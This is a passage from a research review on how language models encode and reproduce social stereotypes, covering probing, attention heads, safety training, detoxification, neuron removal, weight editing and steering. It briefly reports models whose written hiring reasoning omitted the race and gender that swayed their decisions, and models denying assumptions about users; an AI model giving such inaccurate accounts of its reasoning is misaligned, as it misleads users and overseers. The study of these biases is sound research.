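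The two results measure different things. A neuron can be influential for two categories while pushing answers towards a stereotype in one and away from it in the other. Such a neuron would count as shared but not as category-agnostic. The high overlap between categories may also reflect the task, because every category used the same fill-in-the-blank instruction. In both studies, disability behaved differently from the other categories in Llama, with its most influential neurons concentrated in early layers instead of the last two.

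The lack of category-agnostic features is a bigger concern for extending toxicity methods to stereotypes than the differences between languages. A single toxic direction works fairly well for many kinds of toxic text, but if no feature has the same effect on stereotypes about age, disability and income, researchers may need to analyse each category separately. The criterion for category-agnostic features is strict, however, so some features may still be partly shared between categories.

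### Attention heads and embeddings

Research on older models found a closer link between recognising stereotypes and using them. In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, RoBERTa and small versions of T5 and Flan-T5. They trained a classifier to detect stereotypes from each model's hidden states, then switched on the model's attention heads one by one, in 250 random orders. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement in accuracy when it is switched on, so it reflects what the head adds to different combinations of other heads.

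Between 15% and 30% of the attention heads accounted for most of the accuracy. In BERT and RoBERTa, the most useful heads were usually in the top four of the 12 layers. Rankings of the heads correlated only 0.10 to 0.42 between datasets, but removing the heads that ranked highest on one dataset also lowered accuracy on the others.

Ma and colleagues then removed these heads from the models. In all six models, this improved a score that rewards good language modelling and no preference for stereotypical sentences. T5-base, for example, preferred stereotypes almost exactly half of the time after losing 62 heads. Using BERT's ranking to remove heads from RoBERTa, or the reverse, worked less consistently, so the choice of heads seems to have mattered. The heads that helped to detect stereotypes therefore also helped to produce a preference for them.

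This evidence has two weaknesses. Much of it relies on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, although Ma and colleagues ranked heads for this experiment using a new dataset of subtler examples, such as calling it "an interesting choice" for a Muslim to become a chemist. BERT and RoBERTa also read a whole text at once, in both directions, whereas current models write text one token at a time. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) has since adapted the method to models that write this way.

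Researchers can also measure bias both inside a model and in its output, then calculate the correlation, as Waldis and colleagues did for toxicity. *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) did this for seven kinds of stereotypes about women. It measured how far each model's embeddings leaned towards women, then checked whether the model's completions did too. The correlation was 0.55 for LLaMA-2-7b-Chat and 0.39 for BERT, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The base version of LLaMA-2 showed no consistent pattern.

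A correlation of 0.55 means the embeddings account for about 30% of the variation in the output. Its p-value of 0.0008 implies a sample of only about 34 items, so the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem associate instruction tuning with a closer match between embeddings and output, but they compared one tuned model with one base model, and the closer match could also reflect how well each follows a request to complete a story. Like the correlations for toxicity, this result is compatible with models using what they encode, but does not test whether they do.

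### Comparing the layers with those for toxicity

If stereotypes depend on context as threats do, probes should find them in later layers than swear words. At first sight the results fit this, since toxicity was easiest to read in the first third of the layers and stereotyped answers about halfway through or slightly later. The table lists the other results on current kinds of models.

| Property | Models | Easiest to read | Strongest influence |
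|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of a text | Six base models | First third of the layers | Layer 7 (OLMo, layers 2–10 tested) |
| Stereotyped answer to a question | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Middle layers | Final layer |
| Stereotyped word in a blank | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not measured | Layers 31–32 |
| Gender-associated wording of a prompt | A model with 28 layers | Layer 5 | Layers 0–7 |
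| Prompt encouraging social stereotypes | Llama and Qwen | Layer 2 (Llama), layer 79 (Qwen) | Not measured |

The last two rows make it doubtful that stereotypes have a typical layer. Using the same prompts for both models, *CogBias* finds the best layer near the bottom of one and far up in the other.

The probes also had different tasks. Waldis and colleagues predicted a toxicity score for a whole text, and a single swear word can raise that score a lot. To recognise a stereotyped answer in MBBQ, a model has to combine, in the hidden states of the last few tokens, information about the question, the people and what happened. That would take more layers even for a question without a stereotype. If the MBBQ probes respond to wrong answers, their middle-layer peak may only show where the models detect a contradiction.

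The results on influence are even harder to compare. Waldis and colleagues skipped only layers 2 to 10 of one model, so they could not have found a peak in the late layers, whereas attribution patching makes a late peak almost inevitable. Toxicity research that examined late layers also found influence there, for example from the toxic vector in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. However, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* used a probe on the last layer only, so it cannot show where toxicity is easiest to read.

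A fair comparison of toxicity and explicit stereotypes would use one model and one set of texts scored for both. Researchers could train a probe for each at every layer, then score what the model writes after they remove either probe's direction or, as a control, a random direction of the same size. Including wrong answers that involve no stereotype would show whether the middle layers matter for stereotypes in particular or for any question that takes some reasoning.

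## What safety training and detoxification do to stereotyping

Developers make models less toxic through general safety training or through detoxification, which targets only toxic text. Researchers would have little reason to analyse stereotypes separately if either method also removed them. Safety training makes models less likely to endorse an openly stated stereotype. Its effect on stereotyped associations in their other answers is harder to measure, and one team reports that it strengthens some of these associations.

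### Detoxified models and minority language

Early research on side effects looked at how well detoxified models handle language by and about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium with four methods. One of them, PPLM, is an early form of steering that adjusts the model's hidden states as it writes, using a classifier trained on those states to lower the predicted toxicity. On harmless tweets, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in what the researchers call White-aligned English, but by 4.3 for those that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

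Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on White-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. With the strongest setting of GeDi, a detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers who compared continuations found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject after prompts in African-American English.

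Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments target minorities, so words for minorities tend to appear in comments labelled toxic. A method that learns from these labels steers the model away from minorities as well as from abuse. Several methods for finding toxic neurons also rely on comments from Jigsaw, so they could have the same flaw.

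Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Combining training data filtering, PPLM steering and output filtering cut the model's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.72 to 0.25. But detoxification left the model less able to produce text, even positive text, about marginalised groups or in their dialects.

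Neither team measured stereotypes, but their results show how a count of stereotypes could mislead. Suppose a model mentions Muslims in 100 of 1,000 stories, and 20 of those 100 contain a stereotype about them. After detoxification, it mentions Muslims in only 40 of 1,000 stories, and 8 of those 40 contain a stereotype. The count has fallen by 60%, but the model still stereotypes Muslims in a fifth of the stories that mention them. Researchers who compare models before and after detoxification should divide the number of texts that contain a stereotype by the number that mention the group.

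### Judging people by their dialect

A model can also stereotype people by their dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African-American English and in standard American English, then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, "lazy" or "intelligent". One version used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The test was implicit because the prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models openly about African Americans.

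The implicit associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that people had reported in similar experiments since 1933. They also affected the models' decisions. When the models judged hypothetical murder cases from only a text by the defendant, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time if the text was in African-American English and 22.8% of the time if it was in standard English.

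To find out what safety training changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. On a scale where zero means no association, the strength of explicit stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119. That of implicit stereotypes went from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it, which fits these numbers. They also write that models trained on human feedback show stronger implicit prejudice, but this comparison does not establish that. It used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a moderate change in either direction, and the two models may differ in more than human feedback.

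### Passing explicit tests and failing implicit ones

The same split appears when a prompt names the groups. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on standard tests. It correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, for instance. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and had it write one of two group labels next to each. They calculated

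bias = share of group A's words that fit the stereotype of A + share of group B's words that fit the stereotype of B − 1

In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the bias is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white", so the bias is 1, the maximum.

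Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes by asking them to sort words, and found an average bias for 19 of the stereotypes. The models never refused this task, but they refused about 20% of a second set of prompts, which asked for decisions about people. In response to one of these prompts, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people.

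GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it compared two. Its answer was yes 91% of the time when it was asked whether a female student should study science. A comparison forces the model to give one person the better role, so a slight bias is enough to decide the answer.

GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. When the bias score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its own word list may have influenced the decision that followed. The study shows that stereotypes remain after safety training, but it included no base versions of the eight models, so it cannot show whether the training weakened or strengthened them.

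### Llama 3 before and after safety training

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The team includes Bai and Hofmann, so the study extends their earlier work rather than checking it independently. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs that differ in how openly they ask about a stereotype. An implicit prompt lists two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells the model to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. The explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that one colour word is more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other prompts use words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives.

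The table gives the results for the base version of Llama 3 70B and for the Instruct version, which has had safety training.

| Test | Base | Instruct | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees that "black" goes with the bad word | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training reduces explicit bias and amplifies implicit bias. The first claim is convincing, but the second result may have a simpler explanation, that training made the model express an existing association more consistently without strengthening it. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so it may often guess, which would pull its scores on both tests towards 50%. If the base model had the same preference as the Instruct model but guessed on two thirds of the prompts, it would score about 64% on the implicit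 test, which is what Sun and colleagues found.

### Whether "black" means a race or a colour

When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the Instruct model gave the biased answer 38.5% of the time, less often than by chance. When they kept the original words but told the model to treat them purely as colours, it gave the biased answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the instruction. This suggests that the model was already treating the words as colours.

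To test this inside the model, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B models:

1. Run a word-association prompt and save the hidden state of "black" or "white" at one layer.
2. Run a second prompt, which asks whether "something" refers to race or color, with the saved hidden state in place of the one for "something".
3. Measure how much the patch changes the probabilities of the answers "race" and "color", then average the changes over all the layers from which the state can come.

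The race-blind score is

change in the probability of "color" − change in the probability of "race"

If a patch raises "color" by 0.15 and lowers "race" by 0.05, for example, the score is 0.20. A positive score means the hidden state points more towards colour, and a negative score more towards race.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
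| "Black" and "white", described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The Instruct model clearly represents the ambiguous words as colours and the names as racial. Sun and colleagues propose that representing race activates what the model has learned about avoiding racism. If the model represents only a colour, this learning stays inactive and the model gives the biased answer.

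They also conclude that the base model is more aware of race, since its scores are close to zero or slightly negative. But its score is close to zero even for names like DeShawn, which clearly indicate race. A test that barely distinguishes those names from colours is weak evidence of what the base model represents. The base model may just be bad at answering multiple-choice questions about a word's meaning.

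If the Instruct model takes "black" to be a colour, it is also doubtful that pairing the word with "grenade" is a stereotype, because the association isn't about people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever it can plausibly be read as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That definition makes sense for measuring the effect on readers, but less so for finding out what a model associates with Black people, where the 38.5% for names is more relevant than the 91.4% for colour words. Bai and colleagues likewise found less bias for names of African origin than for the word "black". GPT-4's decisions were still biased when names were used, though, and it tended to recommend applicants with Black names for lower-status jobs.

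### Making the model represent race

If the biased answers arise because the model fails to represent race, adding that representation should reduce them. Sun and colleagues saved the hidden states of "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white" and injected them into the implicit prompts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, over ten consecutive layers at a time. On average, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The effect was strongest in early layers, and injections that began after layer 18 of 32 had little effect.

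This is better evidence than a correlation, but each result for a type of word comes from only 40 prompts. The drop for weapons from 90% to 57.5% is therefore a drop from 36 biased answers to 23. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction is 12 to 39 percentage points.

An unbiased score on this test is 50%, so anything that makes the model answer more randomly will also look like an improvement. Injecting hidden states from an unrelated text, or from "Color: black and white", would have shown whether the effect depends on race in particular. Sun and colleagues report no such control. The weak effect in later layers isn't a substitute, because by then the model may already have passed on the relevant information from the two words.

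The researchers also trained the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" refer to race. Training only the first 20 layers reduced biased answers on the implicit test from 97.3% to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, but the share of responses that failed to give an answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Training only the later layers was less effective and raised that share to 17.4%.

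This larger effect is harder to attribute to how the model interprets two words, because the training examples answer ambiguous questions with statements about racial discrimination, such as unequal enforcement of workplace policies. They taught the model to discuss racism as well as to interpret the words as referring to race, and either change could have reduced the bias.

The choice of model also complicates the explanation, because the researchers found the contrast between low explicit and high implicit bias in the 70B model but tested its cause in the 8B model, which does not show it. Before this extra training, the 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, and all the interventions concern a single pair of words, which also name colours. "Woman" and "Muslim" have no equally common second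 meaning, so the same mechanism may not operate for gender or religion.

### How far the parallel with toxicity goes

Waldis and colleagues found that models that encode more about a toxic prompt tend to write less toxic text. The injection experiment seems to show something similar for stereotypes, since Llama gave fewer biased answers once its hidden states represented race. In both cases, information about a sensitive subject seems to help a model avoid harmful output. Bai and colleagues had already warned that a "race-blind" model might be unable to detect stereotypes.

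The parallel is only suggestive, because the two studies measured different information. Waldis and colleagues measured how much information about toxicity the hidden states contain. The equivalent for stereotyping would be information about whether an answer is stereotypical, but Sun and colleagues tested for information about whether a word refers to a race. A model can represent that a character is Black without representing that the story stereotypes him.

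More information about race does not always go with less bias. Sun and colleagues also had each model describe in words its own hidden states for "black" and "white", and counted how many descriptions concerned race.

| Prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 129.6 | 51.9 |
| Implicit | 96.4 | 24.8 |

In the Instruct model, descriptions of race are more common for explicit prompts, where the 70B version shows little bias, than for implicit ones. But for explicit prompts, the Instruct model mentions race much less often than the base model does. If these counts come from the 70B models, as the published examples do, the model that mentions race less also agrees with far fewer stereotypes. Toxicity research has a similar exception, in which DPO reduced both toxic output and the encoding of toxicity.

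The parallel is still a good reason to be cautious about removing group information from a model, because removal might weaken a stereotype but might also delete information the model needs to recognise one.

### Which stereotypes models refuse to complete

Safety training seems to help more clearly when a bias involves hostility. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured "us" and disparaged "them", but only some of the tuned models did. This comparison is much broader than one between a single pair of Llama models, but it measures attitudes towards "us" and "them" rather than beliefs about particular groups.

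*Redirected, Not Removed* tests seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for specific stereotypes. Its authors all work at Enkrypt AI, an AI safety vendor with a commercial interest in finding problems that standard tests miss. They gave the models seven tasks, ranging from open questions about whom to favour to filling in blanks. The stereotype score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, excluding refusals and unusable responses, so 0.5 means no preference.

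The results for Decision Making, one of the paper's two explicit tasks, contradict its main claim that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. In one prompt, the model must choose which of two people from different groups may eat with the village elders. Every model scored between 0.91 and 1.00, meaning it almost always chose the person from the more privileged group. Four of the seven models had a higher average score on explicit tasks than on implicit ones.

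Even the paper's own example of the split goes in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on Decision Making, which is explicit, and only 0.57 on completing sentences, which is implicit. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when choosing the more plausible of two sentences, but 0.99 when filling in blanks. Scores therefore depend heavily on the task, as the paper also argues, but the distinction between explicit and implicit tasks does not explain the differences.

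The Decision Making scores need checking. Models refused 16% of these prompts on average, yet no model has more than 1,361 scored answers to the 2,478 prompts, and GPT-OSS-120B has 136. The other unscored responses were presumably off-topic or otherwise unusable. One of the implicit tasks has a different flaw. It tells the model to assign people to roles according to "common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer shows that the model knows the stereotype but not whether it would apply it unprompted.

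The refusals are more informative. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the models were asked to choose a group to complete a sentence containing negative descriptions, such as "polluted" or "criminal", or positive ones, such as "pure" or "respected". The table shows how often they refused, averaged over the seven models.

| Type of group | Refused negative descriptions | Refused positive descriptions |
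|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Political affiliation | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Religion | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Accent | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Safety training would produce this pattern if it acted mainly on the part of stereotyping that overlaps with toxicity. Calling one caste polluted is insulting, while calling another pure sounds like praise, but both support the same hierarchy. The models may even be reacting to words such as "criminal" rather than to the stereotype. Repeating the negative prompts with people from no particular group would test this.

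The protection against negative stereotypes is also limited. The models refused about 14% of the negative prompts about race, and when they chose a group, they almost always chose the stereotyped one.

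## What removing or steering internal components does to stereotyping

Safety training leaves many stereotypes in place, so researchers have also tried to weaken them inside the model, using much the same tools that reduce toxicity. These experiments test the fourth condition, that changing what the hidden states encode changes the output as intended. The intended change is harder to define for stereotypes than for toxicity, where the model should write fewer insults. A model that stereotypes less might decline to guess who struggled with the phone, assign two sentences equal probability, or give two job applicants the same answer, and a method can achieve one of these without the others.

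### Removing the neurons a probe relies on

In the thesis *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza searched GPT-2 Small and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for neurons that encode stereotypes and then switched them off. One search compared how strongly each GPT-2 neuron responded to a stereotypical word and to two alternatives in the same StereoSet sentence. Some of the resulting ratios exceeded 700,000, but a ratio can get that large because the response to an alternative is close to zero. Switching off the top-ranked neurons one at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotype by 0.03% or less on average, and in 41% to 51% of cases the stereotype became more likely.

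The other search adapted the method of Ma and colleagues. D'Souza trained a probe on the outputs of the attention heads to tell stereotypical sentences from their counterparts, then ranked the heads, and the neurons within the best heads, by how much they helped the probe. The probe was about 73% accurate for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama, but no better than chance without the top 5% of neurons. However, switching off about 400 of these neurons in the models themselves barely changed their preference for stereotypes on StereoSet, where an unbiased model would score 50%. GPT-2's score fell from 55.97% to 55.85%, and Llama's from 58.22% to 57.68%.

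D'Souza suggests that many other parts of the model carry the same information, so the residual stream takes it past the missing neurons. A probe trained only on GPT-2's embeddings, before the first layer, also reached 73%, which supports both this explanation and a simpler one. Embeddings reflect which words a sentence contains but not how they relate to each other, so the probe may only have learned which words are common in StereoSet's stereotypical sentences. Neurons that help to recognise those words may have nothing to do with the model's preference.

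### Choosing neurons by their effect

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, instead chose neurons by their influence on the output of BERT, a model that can fill in blanks. With help from GPT-4o mini, they extracted 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs and wrote ten sentences for each, such as "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic", where the missing group is "young people". They used the same kind of gradient method as Gamboa and colleagues to find the neurons that most raised the probability of the missing group. In the four standard versions of BERT, only one to three neurons per stereotype qualified on average.

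Switching off the neurons for a whole category, usually fewer than 20, raised BERT's perplexity when predicting the missing group by an average ratio of 1.71 to 2.34, depending on the version. For stereotypes from other categories, the ratio was 1.30 to 2.03. In one version the two ratios were close (2.34 and 2.03), so removing neurons chosen for age, for example, disturbed predictions about religion or disability nearly as much as predictions about age.

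The drop in certainty was also close to inevitable, because the researchers had selected the neurons for raising the same probabilities they later measured. A lower probability for "young people" also doesn't mean that BERT's output is less stereotyped. BERT might fill the blank with "teenagers" instead, or describe immigrants as lazy.

Voria and colleagues also tested performance on five software engineering tasks, such as recognising rude comments between developers. They describe the changes as within 2–3%, but their table lists average accuracy losses of 0.23 for recognising sentiment and 0.20 for tone. These averages combine versions of BERT trained for the task, which lost nothing on either, with a version without that training, which lost 0.46 and 0.40. The latter had never learned the labels, so its accuracy probably meant little even before the neurons were removed. The averages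 therefore overstate the side effects, at least for a BERT model trained for a single task.

### Attention heads and the controls they need

*Bias A-head?* (2023) takes a similar approach to attention heads, using gradients to estimate how much each head contributes to a bias score. According to D'Souza's summary, a few heads contribute disproportionately, and masking them lowers measured bias with little loss of performance. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, credits this work with precautions that later studies dropped. It tested the model on a second bias measure, because selecting and evaluating heads with the same measure would be circular, and it masked the lowest-scoring heads for comparison.

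Alam then audited a newer method, DiffHeads, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DiffHeads removes heads that score highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones. The models play a persona and answer questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" in their own words. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines or hedges. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when it had to answer directly, but only 22.5% of the time when it first reasoned step by step.

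Alam selected ten such heads in each model and switched them off for 80 new questions. Neither this set nor any other that Alam tested reduced the share of unfair answers. Switching off heads chosen in the same way for *fair* answers reliably stopped the models from refusing, so the experiment was able to detect an effect. This suggests that a few heads can control whether a model declines to answer, a behaviour that comes largely from safety training, without controlling which group it picks when it answers.

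The audit also shows how easily such experiments can mislead. When Alam removed random heads from the same layers, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100%, so comparing against only one random set could have led to almost any conclusion. One version of the head selection seemed to reduce Llama's unfair answers by 13 percentage points, but 31% of the output was too garbled to classify. Alam excluded this version because a model that no longer writes sensible sentences also stops picking groups.

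It is also unclear what the heads' scores measure. Answer length does not explain them, although in Qwen they correlated at −0.95 with a ranking based only on length. When Alam requested long and short answers to the same questions, length explained just 1% of the variation in scores among the short answers. But unfair short answers almost always named a group and fair ones almost never did, so the heads could be responding to words such as "women" rather than to bias.

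Differences in method can explain why these studies got different results. Voria and colleagues found a large effect when they measured the same probabilities they had used for selection. D'Souza selected neurons with a probe, measured the model's preferences and found almost no effect. Ma and colleagues also selected with a probe and did reduce preferences, but they removed many whole heads (62 from T5-base) from older models. Alam's audit had the strictest controls and the most realistic output, though its ten heads were only about 1% of Qwen's 784. Removing a few toxic neurons did little to reduce toxicity either. The toxicity methods that worked better changed thousands of neurons slightly or removed a whole direction, so the failure to remove stereotypes by removing a few neurons doesn't by itself show that stereotypes differ from toxicity.

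### Editing the weights

BiasEdit changes the model permanently, using small networks that learn which adjustments to make. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, start from StereoSet sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", where "soft" is the stereotype, "determined" the anti-stereotype and "fish" the meaningless option. The networks adjust the weights of a few layers to minimise

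loss = difference between the predictions for "soft" and "determined" + λ × change in the predictions for "fish"

The first term makes the model treat the stereotype and its opposite alike. The second discourages changes to everything else, and λ sets its weight. The table gives the results for gender. The synonym columns come from a further test that replaced words such as "soft" with synonyms. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

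| Model | Stereotypes preferred, before | After | With synonyms, before | With synonyms, after | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6% | 49.4% | 52.5% | 52.5% | −8.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.3% | 48.6% | 51.8% | 51.8% | −4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 46.2% | 48.2% | 58.2% | −8.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.3% | 49.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | −13.4 |

The edits removed nearly all of the preference on the original sentences. Xu and colleagues describe the impact on language ability as little to none, but the edited Llama chose nonsensical text over meaningful text considerably more often than before. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, while its scores on two other general tests changed less.

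The synonym columns are more troubling, because replacing a few words brought all four models close to 50% before any editing. That left hardly any preference to remove, and in Mistral the edit created one. Either the models' gender stereotypes depend on exact words, or StereoSet measures something other than stereotypes. The second explanation is plausible because StereoSet's options are poorly written. The results for religion are more encouraging, with GPT-2's preference on the synonym test falling from 64.3% to 55.8%. Llama's edited scores are less reliable, because for all three categories they match its scores on the original sentences to within 0.01 points, which looks like a copying error.

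The goal of a 50% score is also a problem, because a model could reach it while writing plenty of stereotypes of both kinds. "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" is itself a generalisation about girls. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated BiasEdit only on sentences, not on text generation. They trained one editor for gender, race and religion together and tested it on the same three categories, so their results don't show whether the edits help with age or disability.

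### Steering vectors that work best on BBQ

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does not change the model's weights. It trains a linear classifier to recognise hidden states that precede a biased answer, and adds a steering vector only when the classifier detects such a state. The vector is computed from contrasting pairs of prompts.

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, in *Shifting Perspectives*, tuned eight steering vectors on BBQ, one for each social category, and tested them on several benchmarks. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and 1% on StereoSet. StereoSet's flaws may account for some of the difference, but a vector that weakened the stereotypes themselves should have helped more on StereoSet. The vectors may instead push the model towards BBQ's "not enough information" answer, which would do little to reduce stereotyping when the model writes a story.

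### Features that affect the wrong bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how steering affects biases it was not meant to change. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics. At strengths between −5 and 5, the model's general knowledge barely declined. Beyond that range, it declined sharply for all 29 features.

One feature in Claude is active in discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ by 10%, although it might have been expected to make Claude more alert to such bias. It also increased age bias by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. Anthropic stresses that a feature's effect on the output need not match the texts that activate it. Reading feature descriptions is therefore an unreliable way to find a "stereotype feature". It is more reliable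 for toxicity, because a feature that is active on swear words usually promotes swear words.

Two features with more general names, "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple Perspectives", tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. At strength 5, "Multiple Perspectives" reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. Like the vectors tuned on BBQ, these features may mainly encourage caution.

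All these scores come from multiple-choice questions. The appendix to *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) does include some text written by Claude, such as completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude used both "she" and "he". There are too few completions to show whether steering changes the proportion.

### Why proportions are hard to steer

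Lower toxicity is always better as long as the text stays fluent, but when a model defaults to a stereotype, such as the female secretary, the goal is a balanced proportion of each group. *DSO*, a paper from Apple on models that process images and text, reports that current steering methods struggle with this kind of task, in which each group should be equally likely.

A steering vector of fixed strength will rarely correct imbalances of different sizes. Suppose a model makes 90% of its secretaries women (odds of 9 to 1) and 60% of its teachers (odds of 1.5 to 1). A vector that divides the odds by 9 brings the secretaries to exactly 50% but reduces the share of women among teachers to 14%. A vector tuned on teachers would leave most secretaries female. Real models are less regular than this example, but the same problem applies. *DSO* uses reinforcement learning to find a better intervention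 by optimising the steering directly for its outcome.

### Steering what a model assumes about its user

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested steering on longer written answers, focusing on stereotypes about the user. In 14,000 constructed conversations, users asked Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B for advice on food, drinks, hobbies and personality traits, some neutral and some stereotypical of a group. The researchers also trained probes on the hidden states to detect which group the model inferred the user belonged to.

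After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma predicted that the user was Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. The models almost never admitted making such an assumption when the user asked directly. But when a user who had never mentioned their background asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

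Neplenbroek and colleagues steered a model towards a group by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for that group to the hidden states. This worked well when users had stated their identity and then talked about things stereotypical of another group. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the model's top prediction in more than 77% of cases, and answers mentioned it more often. When the multiple was too large, the answer contained only the group's name.

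When users had not stated an identity, steering towards the probe's "no information" class made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group more often. The probe had learned this class from greetings that mentioned no group. That is enough to recognise missing information, but adding the class's weights doesn't delete an assumption the model has already made. This is a problem for stereotypes, where the usual aim is to have the model assume nothing. The successful half of the experiment counted mentions of groups, which doesn't measure whether the model's answers are stereotyped. For example, a model that has correctly identified its user as a teenage girl can still recommend the mall.

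### Neutralising race and gender in hiring

If pushing a model towards neutrality doesn't work, researchers can fix its representation of a group at a neutral value. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied this method to simulated hiring. Models read real résumés, with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

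The instruction worked with short prompts. But when the researchers added details about the employer, such as Meta's description of its company culture, Mistral Small 24B invited Black candidates 11 percentage points more often than White ones with the same résumé. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the candidate's name changed the decision.

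Karvonen and Marks could change the hidden states only in the four open models. They took the difference between the average hidden states for two groups, in a separate set of artificial examples, and rescaled it to get a direction u of length 1. They then applied the following edit at every layer and every token:

new h = h − (h · u − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If texts about women average 4 along the gender direction and texts about men average 2, then b is 3, and the edit gives every résumé a value of 3. Plain ablation would set that value to 0, which may be far from the values the model normally computes. In early trials, ablation left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

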